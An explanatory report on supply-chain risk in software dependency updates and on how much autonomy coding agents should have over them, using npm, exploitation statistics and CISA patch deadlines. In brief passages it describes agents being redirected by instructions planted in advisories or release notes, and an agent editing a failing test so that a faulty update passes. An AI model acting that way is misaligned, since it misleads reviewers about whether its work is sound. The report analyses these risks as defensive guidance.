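# How much autonomy AI agents should have over software updates and dependency choices

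## What an update decision involves and what is at risk

Software developers rarely write all the code that their programs run. A developer who needs a web server or a date parser usually downloads a package, a ready-made piece of code that someone else maintains, from a public service called a package registry. The largest registry, npm, serves JavaScript and held more than 3 million packages in September 2024, according to *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025). Third-party code that a project uses is called a dependency. Its maintainers publish new releases that fix bugs, close security holes, add features and sometimes break the programs that use it. The developers of each of those programs have to decide whether and when to install each release.

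For years developers made update decisions themselves, with help from update bots, simple programs that propose new versions according to fixed rules. Coding agents now make some of these decisions. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it edit files, run commands and propose changes to a project. How much of the work to leave to an agent depends on what an update does to a running system.

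### From manifest to running code

A web service written for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, might use the popular web framework Express to answer requests. The developer types one command, and npm (the name of both the registry and its command-line tool) adds the line `"express": "^5.1.0"` to the project's manifest, `package.json`. Express is now a direct dependency because it is listed in the manifest.

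That one line also brings in the packages that Express depends on. licenses.dev's *express v5.1.0* lists 66 further entries, 27 that Express depends on directly and 39 that those packages need in turn. (The package statuses appears twice, in two versions; npm can install both side by side.) All 66 are transitive dependencies of the web service. For example, Express needs a debugging utility named debug, which needs a millisecond converter named ms, so the service depends on ms although nobody on the team chose it.

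Sixty-six dependencies is not an unusual number. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) resolved the full dependency trees of 50 popular projects in each of ten ecosystems. The npm projects averaged 30.9 direct and 52.8 transitive dependencies, while Java projects from the Maven registry averaged only 5.4 direct but 74.9 transitive. Counts vary hugely around these averages, and applications can have far more dependencies than the popular packages in that sample. Of the GitHub repositories that He and colleagues studied, 26% had at least 498 dependencies in all.

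The caret in `^5.1.0`, which npm adds by default, allows any version from 5.1.0 up to, but not including, 6.0.0. npm's *package.json*, the reference page for the manifest, lists the alternatives. `~5.1.0` allows only 5.1.0 and later 5.1 releases, a bare `5.1.0` allows only that exact release (developers call this pinning), and an asterisk allows any version.

Such ranges make sense only if version numbers have an agreed meaning, which semantic versioning (SemVer) provides. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* requires developers to raise the third number (patch) for compatible bug fixes, the second (minor) for compatible new features and the first (major) for changes that can break other people's programs. Developers apply these rules themselves and sometimes get them wrong. The rules also cover only compatibility, so an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account can label a malicious release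 as a patch, and every project with a caret range will accept it.

npm installs the latest version of each package within the range the manifest allows, so the same manifest can produce different code on different days. To prevent this, npm also writes a lockfile, `package-lock.json`. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, the lockfile lists every package in the tree with its exact version, the address it came from, a hash (a fingerprint of the file) and a flag if the package has an install script. A build server can then run `npm ci`, a stricter form of installation that, according to npm, stops with an error if the manifest and lockfile don't match and never rewrites either file.

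The lockfile is a good control, but it has limits. Its hash shows whether someone altered a file after npm recorded the hash, but gives no protection if the release was malicious from the start. Library authors cannot pass their lockfiles on to the projects that use the library. Whenever someone regenerates the lockfile, npm resolves all the version ranges in the dependency tree again, including those set by packages the team has never heard of.

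This is also why pinning protects less than it seems to. He et al. simulated how npm would have resolved the dependency trees of real projects over twelve months. As expected, pinning direct dependencies left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. But it did not reduce their exposure to malicious updates, and in trees of 498 or more packages it increased that exposure because of how npm resolves overlapping version requirements. These results apply to freshly resolved trees; a committed lockfile does fix the transitive versions until it is next regenerated.

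Until mid-2026, npm automatically ran any install scripts that came with a package. They ran on the machine doing the installation, often a developer's laptop or a build server full of access tokens. GitHub, the code-hosting company that owns npm, reports that attackers use these scripts to steal credentials without waiting for anyone to start the program. Version 12 of npm, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, blocks the scripts unless the project allows them. It also blocks dependencies that come from a Git repository or a bare web address. Git dependencies had been a serious risk even with scripts switched off, because a configuration file inside one could replace the Git program itself, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains.

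The project keeps its list of permitted scripts in `package.json`, so anyone who can edit that file, including an agent, can add a package and permit its script in the same edit. The new default also doesn't restrict packages' ordinary code. Once the team deploys the service to the servers that customers reach, Express and everything it loads run with the service's access to its database and secrets.

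Outside code can also get in through build servers, which run workflows (scripted steps that test and package the program). GitHub describes a common flaw in which a workflow starts as soon as a stranger proposes a change and runs the stranger's code before anyone has accepted the change.

### The decisions inside an "update"

People use "updating" for at least eight different decisions. They differ in what they let into a system, so a policy that treats them alike will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

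| Decision | In the example service | What it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a package | Someone adds a date library | The library and its whole tree, often from maintainers new to the project |
| Choosing its version | `^5.1.0`, `~5.1.0` or `5.1.0` | One release today; with a range, later releases too |
| Taking a routine release | A newer Express 5 with small bug fixes | New code from known maintainers, with no urgent reason to hurry |
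| Taking a security fix | A release that closes a published hole | New code of the same kind, but each day of delay has a cost |
| Moving to a new major version | Express 5 to a future Express 6 | A lot of new code, plus changes to the service's own code |
| Merging | The proposed change joins the main code | Nothing further, but every later build now includes it |
| Deploying | The servers start running the new build | Nothing further, but the code now reaches live data |
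| Changing the update rules | Permitting a script, shortening a waiting period | Possibly anything, later, with nobody looking again |

A developer or agent adding a package can overlook the earlier question of whether the project needs one. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) divides the choice into five decisions: whether to use an outside library, whether one already in the project would do, which package to take, which version, and how to write it into the manifest. Tests catch few mistakes of this kind. Code that includes an unnecessary library can pass every test and still leave the team relying on more outside developers it doesn't know.

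A routine release and a security fix look the same on disk, where each appears as a changed version number and a new hash, but they differ in how much harm a delay can do. Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, holds routine releases back for a default cooldown period but proposes security fixes immediately.

Approving, merging, and deploying a change each need a separate permission. *Why Dependabot auto-merge fails on protected branches (and how to fix it)* (Claerhout, 2026) describes an automated workflow that could approve a change but not merge it, because GitHub treats approving as a review and merging as writing to the main code. The separation caused an unwanted error in this case, but it is useful to anyone who wants to limit an agent.

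The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. npm's manifest has an `overrides` field, which can replace a package anywhere in the dependency tree with another version, a different package or a branch of a Git repository. Teams need it to force a patched version of a transitive dependency when the package that requires it has not yet adopted the patch. A reviewer sees one more line in a familiar file, but that line can replace a package five levels down. Loosening a merge rule has a broader effect because it also applies to future changes.

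### Update bots and coding agents

Dependabot is a rule-based tool that compares a project's dependencies with a database of published vulnerabilities and raises an alert when it finds a match. It can also open a pull request (a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the main code) to update the dependency to the nearest patched version. It cannot rewrite the project's code when the new version has removed a function that the code calls.

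In April 2026 GitHub began letting customers assign coding agents to fix the problems that Dependabot flags. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* explains that a user can assign an alert to Copilot, Claude or Codex. The agent reads the advisory, looks at how the project uses the package, opens a draft pull request with a fix, and tries to repair any tests that the update breaks. Users can assign several agents to the same alert, and each opens its own draft. If a package contains malware and no patched version exists, an agent can move the project back to the last version known to be safe. GitHub warns that the fixes may be incomplete or cause new problems, and tells users to review every one.

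Anyone with write access to the project can make the assignment, and GitHub's *Dependabot alerts* notes that a program can also make it through GitHub's programming interface. No person has to be present at the start, so the reviewer at the end is the person who matters. Microsoft brought a similar service to Azure DevOps, its other platform for software teams, in October 2026. As on GitHub, the agent opens the pull request, and the team "keeps the final decision on what to merge" (Jiang, 2026, *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies*).

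A coding agent takes in more text than an update bot and uses judgment where the bot follows a rule. Outsiders can write advisories, release notes, package descriptions and error messages. A bot extracts only a few fields from these, such as a version number, but a language model reads the whole text and may follow instructions planted in it, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent also has to judge which earlier version is safe, and whether a failing test means that the update is faulty or that the test is out of date. An agent that may edit any file can change the test to make it pass, even when the update is at fault. Teams can give the Azure agent written instructions, such as their own procedure for package updates, but Jiang calls these guidance, and the model can depart from them in a way that a bot can't depart from its rules.

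Agents were changing dependencies well before anyone could assign them alerts. Singla and colleagues counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents on popular GitHub projects. Of these changes, 45% added a package, 29.5% removed one and 25.5% changed a version. The agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities somewhat more often than people did. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found far fewer additions in the same collection of data. Of 26,760 agent pull requests, 29.5% imported a library but only 1.3% added a new dependency, and three quarters of those additions specified a version.

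The two counts are hard to reconcile. One counts changed manifest entries and the other counts pull requests, so a single pull request that sets up a new project can add many entries to the first count but only one to the second. This cannot fully explain the gap, since about 24,000 additions across about 350 pull requests would average nearly 70 each. The samples or the definitions of a new dependency probably differ too. Both studies found that agents add dependencies in real projects, but the rate is uncertain.

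### Three degrees of autonomy

An agent that *proposes* opens a pull request and leaves a person to decide whether to merge it. The GitHub and Azure services both work this way, as does a recipe that GitHub (2026) published in August. In that recipe, an agent goes through Dependabot's open pull requests each morning, groups them by risk, checks that the tests pass and recommends next steps. The person still formally decides, but a developer who merges whatever the agent's summary lists as safe has handed most of the decision to the agent.

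An agent that *merges after fixed checks* may complete a change itself if the change meets conditions that people set beforehand and the agent cannot alter. For example, the tests must pass and the change must be a patch release of a package already in use. This needs no language model. The workflow that Claerhout presents as typical automatically approves and merges Dependabot's patch and minor updates. Newer products use a model in the check. In its November 2026 announcement, *AutoMerge approves your pull requests*, the vendor Dash0 describes AI evaluators that score each pull request and approve those that meet the customer's rules. The threshold is fixed, but the score is a model's judgment, so this is a weaker fixed check than a test result or a release date.

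An agent that *deploys* also puts the merged code into service, without a person in between.

Permission to propose or merge an update can allow more than it appears to. An agent that only proposes an update usually has to install the new release and run the tests to see whether it works, so a malicious package may already have run on the agent's machine, with access to any credentials there, before a reviewer sees the pull request. Many teams also deploy automatically after every merge, so an agent that can merge can also deploy, even if the policy lists these as separate permissions.

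### Two opposed risks

Each of these decisions trades off two risks. Late-patch risk is the expected harm from running a version with a known security hole when a fix is available but the team has not yet installed it. Attackers can learn from the published fix where the hole is, then look for services that still run the old version. Compromise risk is the expected harm from installing a release that contains malicious code. Typically, an attacker steals a maintainer's account or subverts the build, then publishes a hijacked release, which is a malicious version of a legitimate package. The hijacked release is distributed through the same channel as any bug fix.

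The caret range in the example would bring in a repaired version of Express at the next fresh installation, but it would bring in a malicious one just as quickly. Waiting gives other people time to discover a malicious release, but it also leaves attackers longer to exploit an unpatched vulnerability. Removing a package that the service does not need lowers both risks. An urgent security fix can involve both, because an attacker can present a hijacked release as one.

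He et al. consider malicious updates rarer than published vulnerabilities but arguably more worrying, because many of those vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, while injected code can do damage immediately. That ranking depends on how many vulnerabilities attackers actually exploit and how soon after publication they start.

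## How quickly unpatched software is attacked

Attackers use only a small share of published vulnerabilities. Developers usually call a published vulnerability a CVE, after Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public scheme that gives each one an identifier. A team that treats every CVE as an emergency spends most of its effort on vulnerabilities that nobody attacks, and rushes to install a lot of brand-new code. But a few CVEs draw attacks within hours, and a team that patches everything on one slow schedule will still be vulnerable when that happens.

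### Estimating late-patch risk

A rough estimate needs three quantities:

- *p*, the probability that attackers ever exploit the flaw
- *T*, the time to exploit, in days from disclosure to the first known attack
- *D*, the number of days from disclosure until the fix is running on the team's own servers, including any wait for the maintainers to publish one

Attackers get an opening if *T* is smaller than *D*. Let *F(D)* be the share of exploited flaws that attackers have begun to use by day *D*. Then:

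chance that attacks begin before the fix is in place = *p* × *F(D)*

The risk of patching late is the chance that attacks begin before the patch is installed, multiplied by the expected harm if they do. That harm depends on whether outsiders can reach the service, whether the service calls the vulnerable code, what data it holds, and how long it stays vulnerable after attacks begin.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) has figures for *p* and *F*. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, added 495 CVEs to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. That is about 1.4 for every 100 CVEs published in the same six months. For 23.4% of the 495, the evidence of attacks dates from the day of publication or earlier. For another 15.2% it dates from the following month, and for 31.5% from later in the first year. The remaining 30% were more than a year old.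 Multiplying these shares by 1.4% gives an estimate for an average CVE:

| Fix in place | Exploited flaws already under attack, *F(D)* | Chance for an average CVE, *p* × *F(D)* |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of publication | 23.4% | 0.33% |
| After 31 days | 38.6% | 0.54% |
| After a year | 70.1% | 0.98% |

Waiting a month instead of patching at once adds about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly one CVE in 470, to the share of CVEs that attackers start using before the patch is installed. For a project with 50 CVEs a year, there is about a one-in-ten chance that attackers start using at least one of them during the extra month, though they may never use it against that project.

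The estimate is crude because it divides attacks in one half-year by CVEs published in that half-year, although many of the attacks used older CVEs. It also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and VulnCheck warns that evidence often surfaces long after publication, so the true chance for a CVE published today may be higher. A bigger problem is that hardly any CVE is average. The value of *p* is close to 1 for a flaw that gives strangers control of public web servers and close to zero for a flaw in a function that few programs call. A team can use the average to plan its workload, but it needs to know more about a specific flaw before deciding how fast to patch it.

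### What a negative time to exploit means

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). By contrast, VulnCheck's figure for the first half of 2026 is a median of 80 days after the CVE was published.

Both can be right, because a mean is sensitive to extreme values. Suppose attackers began using three flaws 2, 5 and 10 days after the patch, and a fourth 45 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, although the patch came first in three of the four cases. Kutscher's announcement does not give the number of flaws behind the average or how widely their timings vary. He describes exploitation before the patch as routine, which may well be true of the break-ins Mandiant investigates, but the mean alone can't establish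 it.

The two companies also start counting at different points. Kutscher counts from the release of the patch, and VulnCheck from publication of the CVE, which often comes some time after the patch. They look at different victims too. Mandiant investigates serious intrusions, and Kutscher discusses the figure of minus seven days in a passage about espionage groups that attack routers and VPN equipment. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and WordPress plugins made up much of that third.

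Neither sample closely resembles the packages listed in a typical `package.json`. A flaw in a library matters only if the program calls the affected code in a way that an outsider can influence, so the average library flaw is probably less dangerous than the average router flaw. One serious exception was a flaw in React, a JavaScript library that developers install from npm. Moses reported on Amazon's security blog that attackers linked to China were trying to exploit it within hours of its disclosure on December 3, 2025.

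When a flaw has a negative time to exploit, attackers were using it before a patch was available, so no update policy, however fast, could have prevented the earliest attacks. Installing the patch blocks later attacks through that flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so the team also has to look for signs of a break-in.

People also misread these figures by applying them to all vulnerabilities. Time to exploit is measured only for flaws that somebody exploited, so it describes *T* and leaves out *p*. In VulnCheck's data, attackers were already using nearly a quarter of *exploited* vulnerabilities by the day of publication. The share among all CVEs is around a third of one percent, so leaving out the word "exploited" overstates the figure by a factor of about 70. An agent that reads the overstated claim, or a person who writes the agent's instructions after reading it,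 could easily conclude that every security update must be installed immediately.

### Attacks within hours, and the part AI plays

The attacks in October 2026 on PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, were dangerous and are well documented. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reconstructs them, largely from an account by Amazon's threat researchers. In August, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project called Patch the Planet, found two flaws that could let an outsider take over a web server. The PHP Foundation planned to publish the details and the fix together on October 21 at 2 p.m. GMT.

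On October 17 somebody tried the exploit on one of Amazon's honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract attackers. Amazon doesn't know how that person learned of the flaws. On October 20 a user of the forum Hacker News leaked some information about the flaws. At about 2 a.m. the next day, 12 hours before the planned announcement, more exploits began to arrive at Amazon's honeypots. They differed enough to suggest several attackers, though it is unclear whether these early versions would have worked on real systems.

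Attack attempts rose sharply after the announcement. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before disclosure, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes afterwards, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions. A week later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls after attacking targets in four countries, and had breached a network linked to the US government.

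The first exploit came four days before the patch (a time to exploit of minus four days), but nearly all the attempts came after it, and a site that updated within the first hour avoided most of them. Exploits arrived within about a day of the leak, while the fix was still unpublished, so attackers may be able to find a bug from partial information. If so, keeping a fix secret until its release date delays attacks less than maintainers have assumed.

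More often, attackers learn about the flaw from the patch itself. They compare the old code with the new, see which check the maintainers added, and work out what happens without it, a technique called patch-diffing. ELLIO, a company that monitors attack traffic, reported that attackers probably used it against WordPress in July 2026. The first probe came the morning after the fixed version appeared, and working attacks followed that evening. Mass exploitation began about 16 hours after the first probe, less than two days after the fix was released. WordPress had meanwhile forced automatic updates on sites that supported them, so many site owners never had to decide whether to update.

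Comparing two versions of a program and explaining the difference is ordinary work for a coding model, so AI probably speeds this up. The direct evidence is mixed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Moses reported that between October 3 and November 5, 2026, Amazon's decoys received requests from AI agents that criminals were running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing. Some of the requests contained the agents' working memory from the campaigns. This is evidence that criminals use agents to attack systems, but it doesn't show whether those agents exploit new flaws any sooner than people would. In the PHP case, AI helped the defenders find the flaws, and Poireault mentions no sign that it wrote the exploits.

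VulnCheck found little evidence that AI had affected exploitation in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, close to the totals for comparable periods of 2024 (196) and 2025 (194), even though CVE publication had risen 45% in six months. Of 1,061 CVEs that researchers had found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all CVEs. VulnCheck concluded that the danger from AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

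That conclusion rests on data that end in June, before the WordPress and PHP attacks. VulnCheck's own median also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80, so attacks did speed up, though not in the first month. The 1.3% figure measures how often attackers use flaws that AI found, not how quickly AI helps them exploit flaws, whoever found them. Google's later finding deserves more weight as evidence of the current pace.

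Whether attacks are getting faster makes little difference to someone setting an update policy. Attackers began targeting the React flaw within hours and the WordPress flaw within two days, so a team that approves updates at a weekly meeting is already too slow for flaws like these. Faster attacks would mainly increase the number of flaws for which weekly approval is too slow.

### How long fixes take to arrive

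The remaining quantity, *D*, is the time maintainers take to release a fix plus the time the team takes to install it. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured both for the same 832 vulnerabilities (CVEs) in Java libraries from the Maven registry.

Complete dates were available for 593 of the CVEs. In about 82% of these, the fixed release came out before the CVE appeared in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list. For the other 106, users knew about the flaw but had no fixed release to install. Their median wait ranged from a couple of days to more than four months, depending on the severity of the flaw and the order of events, but more severe flaws did not get faster releases.

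Until a patch is released, neither a person nor an agent can install one, but they can remove the package, switch off the affected feature or take the service down. French public administrations and the University of Vienna took websites offline while they waited for the PHP patches. Some versions never get a patch. The PHP project released fixes only for versions 8.2 and later, so anyone on an older version had to move to a newer branch, which can mean rewriting parts of their own code.

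Of the 832 fixes, 43% were silent, meaning that no public link, report or comment identified them as security fixes. Maintainers often keep fixes silent on purpose, because disclosure guidelines advise against drawing attackers' attention to a vulnerability before users can patch it. Silent fixes reached users before disclosure about as often as openly described ones (81.6% against 82.8%).

Many security fixes look exactly like routine releases until the CVE appears, which can be weeks later. A policy that speeds up labeled security fixes and delays all other updates will also delay these unlabeled fixes. Meanwhile, the changed code is public, and attackers can find the vulnerability by comparing versions. The choice of waiting period should account for this risk.

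Hasan and colleagues could date 1,677 cases in which a project adopted a fixed release. In 85% of them, the project adopted it after the CVE was already in the national database, with a median delay of 88 days from that point. In the most common pattern, nobody opened a pull request or an issue for a median of 105 days after disclosure, and the team then made the change on the same day. In the next most common, it took 57.5 days to open one and six more to finish. In a sample of 171 of these requests and issues, only 7% mentioned the vulnerability. Most developers got the fix when they got around to updating, rather than after weighing a security warning for three months.

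If most of the delay comes before anyone proposes the update, an agent that only proposes updates could remove most of it, as long as reviewers keep up. In a smaller group of cases, the pull request was already open 74 days before disclosure, and the team merged it 45 days after disclosure. An agent that opens pull requests faster than people can read them would produce more cases like these.

Large organizations are slow too. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of CVEs that attackers have used, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organizations completely fixed only 26% of cataloged vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to finish a fix rose to 43 days. In VulnCheck's data, attackers are already using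 around two fifths of exploited flaws by then.

#### Does Dependabot make the difference?

Hasan and colleagues also compared projects by their use of Dependabot when they adopted the fix. They separated its security updates, which come only after an advisory is published, from its version updates, which propose new releases regardless of what they contain.

| Dependabot at the time of adoption | Cases | Median days from fixed release to adoption | More than 90 days late |
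|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of it | 993 | 110.6 | 52.9% |
| Security updates only | 542 | 73.2 | 46.9% |
| Version updates configured | 142 | 10.4 | 31.0% |

The gap between 10.4 and 110.6 days may be so large because version updates get a pull request opened early, and that step takes most of the time. Version updates also pick up silent fixes without anyone needing to know that the fixes matter for security.

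Still, the comparison can't prove that Dependabot caused the difference. Teams chose whether to configure it, and those that did probably look after their dependencies better in other ways too. The researchers tested whether the groups differed but did not adjust for how active or well staffed the projects were. Dependabot also dates only from 2017, so the group without it includes all earlier adoptions, along with whatever habits were common then. The 1,677 dated cases are under 4% of the 44,450 pairings of a CVE with a dependent project in the data. Projects that never installed the fix have no adoption date, so they are excluded from every row.

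An opposite bias may make Dependabot look slower than it is. Hasan and colleagues classified each case by what the project was using on the day it adopted the fix. The longer a fix waited, the more time the team had to switch Dependabot on, so some very late adoptions may count against the bot even though it cleared the backlog after the team switched it on. This could account for part of the 31% in the last row.

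Researchers could measure the size of the effect by turning on version updates in randomly chosen projects. Until they do, it is reasonable to expect automatic update proposals to save time, but not to promise that they save a hundred days.

### CISA's deadlines for different kinds of flaw

Patching everything at once is neither possible nor wise, so a policy needs a rule for which flaws to patch first. The most developed public rule is CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive to US civilian agencies from June 10. The directive it replaced set the same two-week deadline for every new entry in the KEV catalog. *BOD 26-04* sets the deadline using four yes-or-no variables. CISA (2026) cited AI as one reason for the change, writing that it "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

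CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines the variables and prints the full table. A machine is *publicly exposed* if untrusted outsiders can reach it over a public network. A flaw is *in KEV* if CISA's catalog lists it. It is *automatable* if attackers can reliably automate every step from finding targets to breaking in. Its *technical impact* is total if the attacker gains full control of the vulnerable software or can read everything on the system, and otherwise partial. The 16 combinations fit into a grid:

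| The flaw | Not in KEV, not exposed | Not in KEV, exposed | In KEV, not exposed | In KEV, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not automatable, partial impact | Next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not automatable, total impact | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + investigation |
| Automatable, partial impact | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Automatable, total impact | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days + investigation | 3 days + investigation |

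"Next upgrade" means the agency may leave the flaw unpatched until the system's next scheduled upgrade or rebuild. "Investigation" means a forensic check for signs that someone has already broken in. This extra step is needed when the time to exploit is negative.

The PHP flaws on a public website belong in the bottom row. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that attackers could take control of a server without a password, and millions of attempts within a day or so leave little doubt that they could automate the attack. The agency has three days to fix the flaws even before they enter the catalog, and once they are in it, the agency must also investigate.

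For a milder case, suppose that ms, the small time converter in the Express example, had a flaw that let anyone freeze the service by sending it a very long piece of text. The impact is partial because the attacker gains no control and sees no data, and nobody has exploited the flaw yet. If an attacker can automate the attack, the deadline is 14 days on a public service and 60 days on one that only staff can reach. An agent that reads only the CVE can't tell which deadline applies, because it also has to know whether the service is public.

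Some flaws in the catalog have a deadline of 14 days instead of three. The table allows 14 days even for a flaw that gives total control, if the machine is not exposed and attackers can't automate the attack, although Tenable's guide states that every listed flaw of this kind gets three days. According to compliancehub.wiki, an old flaw in libuser, a Linux library, got 14 days because attackers can use it only after they have reached the machine.

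The rule sharply reduces the amount of urgent work. Tenable reports that when CISA tried it at one large agency, only 1% of the vulnerabilities CISA found needed fixing within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. A team that followed the same rule could give its agent a short list of emergencies and let most other security fixes go through the normal process.

CISA is supposed to publish three of the four answers in a form that programs can read, so for many flaws a program can look up the deadline without judgment or a language model. But *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, written by Garrity for VulnCheck, found CISA's ratings for automation and impact on only 45.8% of CVEs. (VulnCheck sells ratings that it says cover 90%.) Someone has to rate the flaws that CISA hasn't, and an agent that does so is in effect choosing its own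 deadline. CISA's catalog is also incomplete. Of the 495 CVEs that VulnCheck counted as exploited, it saw attackers use 61 against its own decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

Even a three-day deadline is slow for the worst flaws. According to the newsletter ENKVA, the deadline is counted in calendar days from when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog or the agency finds it on a machine, whichever comes first. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that an October 27 order gave agencies until October 29, eight days after the patch and the start of mass attacks. A private team with a public PHP site would have been foolish to wait eight days to patch.

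Agencies may miss the deadlines anyway. Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that more than 75% of civilian agencies missed the deadline in an earlier directive on cloud security, and that CISA has no power to force them to comply. The new directive's full timetable takes effect on December 7, 2026, 180 days after its release. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, requires its suppliers to follow matching rules by the same date. It will be some time before anyone can measure whether agencies patch faster as a result.

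The directive's table also covers only the risk of patching late. None of its four variables accounts for the chance that the new release is malicious, so a team installing it within three days has to judge that separately.

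## How long malicious releases stay available

A malicious release can infect new victims until the registry removes it. Registries usually remove malicious releases of popular packages within hours, but some malicious releases of obscure packages have stayed up for years. An average lifetime for all malware doesn't describe either case well, and the two cases need different defenses.

### Lookalike packages and hijacked releases

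Most malware on registries arrives in new packages that attackers create to carry it. Many are named to resemble a popular package so that people will install them by mistake, which is known as typosquatting. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes a PyPI package named ethereim, one letter away from the cryptocurrency Ethereum. When someone installed it on Windows, it decrypted a hidden program that fetched more code from the attacker's website.

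A hijacked release reaches people who already use the package, so the attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into choosing it. PyPI's *Incident Report* on two such attacks, against the Python packages LiteLLM and telnyx, also distinguishes new malicious packages from malware injected into widely used ones.

Lookalike packages mainly threaten people and agents that add packages, while hijacked releases threaten those that update them. A waiting period helps much less against lookalikes, because a lookalike may already be two years old when somebody mistypes a package name and adds it to a manifest.

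The best-known figures for how long malicious packages stay available date from two 2020 papers. Ohm and colleagues' *Backstabber's Knife Collection* found that malicious packages had been available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them, though the median was only 67 days. The longest-lived, a version of an abandoned npm package that an attacker had taken over, lasted 1,216 days. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* found that 20% of malicious packages had lasted over 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads.

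Registries now respond much faster once they know about a malicious release. PyPI (2025) handled 66% of that year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. These times are measured from the report, so they exclude how long the package was available before anyone reported it.

Some malware still goes unnoticed for years. Toda and Mori describe a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Arghire (2026) reported in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* that the MALFEX campaign has published eight malicious packages on npm since August 2023. Some of those packages may be much newer than the campaign.

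The malicious LiteLLM releases had over 119,000 downloads in two and a half hours, about three times as many as the credential stealer had in more than three and a half years. Downloads overstate the number of victims, since one build server can download a package many times a day. Still, a short-lived release of a popular package can reach far more machines than an obscure package that stays available for years.

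### Hijacked releases usually last hours

Several organizations have published exposure times for recent attacks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* covers chalk and debug, two small npm packages that attackers hijacked along with about a dozen others. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) covers Nx, a build tool. *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (Dreizler, 2026) lists ten incidents, including one at TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The times for axios come from its maintainer's account.

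| Hijacked package | Date | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | May 2026 | About 30 minutes | Dreizler |
| chalk and debug | September 2025 | About 2 hours | GitHub |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI |
| axios | March 2026 | Just under 3 hours | Axios maintainer |
| Nx | August 2025 | About 4 hours | Datadog Security Labs |

Dreizler reports that the malicious LiteLLM code was available for only 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is better because PyPI runs the registry and measures the time from upload to quarantine.

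The example web service depends on debug through Express, so a fresh installation during those two hours could have put the malicious version on the team's servers. The code would probably have done little there, because it worked in web browsers, where it replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses with the attacker's.

Before the LiteLLM attack, the attackers published malicious versions of Trivy, a security scanner, and through it obtained a token that let them publish to PyPI. Their LiteLLM releases then stole credentials from every machine that installed them, and stolen credentials can give an attacker access to more packages. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version each time instead of using a lockfile.

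In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm by stealing publishing credentials from infected machines and using them to publish malicious versions of other packages, more than 500 versions in all. Dreizler estimates that the first outbreak exposed users for about a day and a second, in November, for about three days. A worm can keep an outbreak going even if the registry removes each release quickly.

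*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides the most systematic set of exposure times. It reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and the longest known exposure was 2.5 days. The removal time of one release is unknown. For another 20, the paper establishes only the latest time the registry could have removed them, so the true median may be shorter.

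A short exposure helps only teams that rarely fetch new releases. Suppose a malicious release is available for three hours. A team that checks for new versions once a week, at a random time, has a 1 in 56 chance of checking during those hours. A daily check raises the chance to 1 in 8, and an hourly check makes it certain. Update bots and agents can check that often, so automating updates without a waiting period removes the accidental protection that slow teams had. In a February 2026 Datadog report, half of the organizations used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

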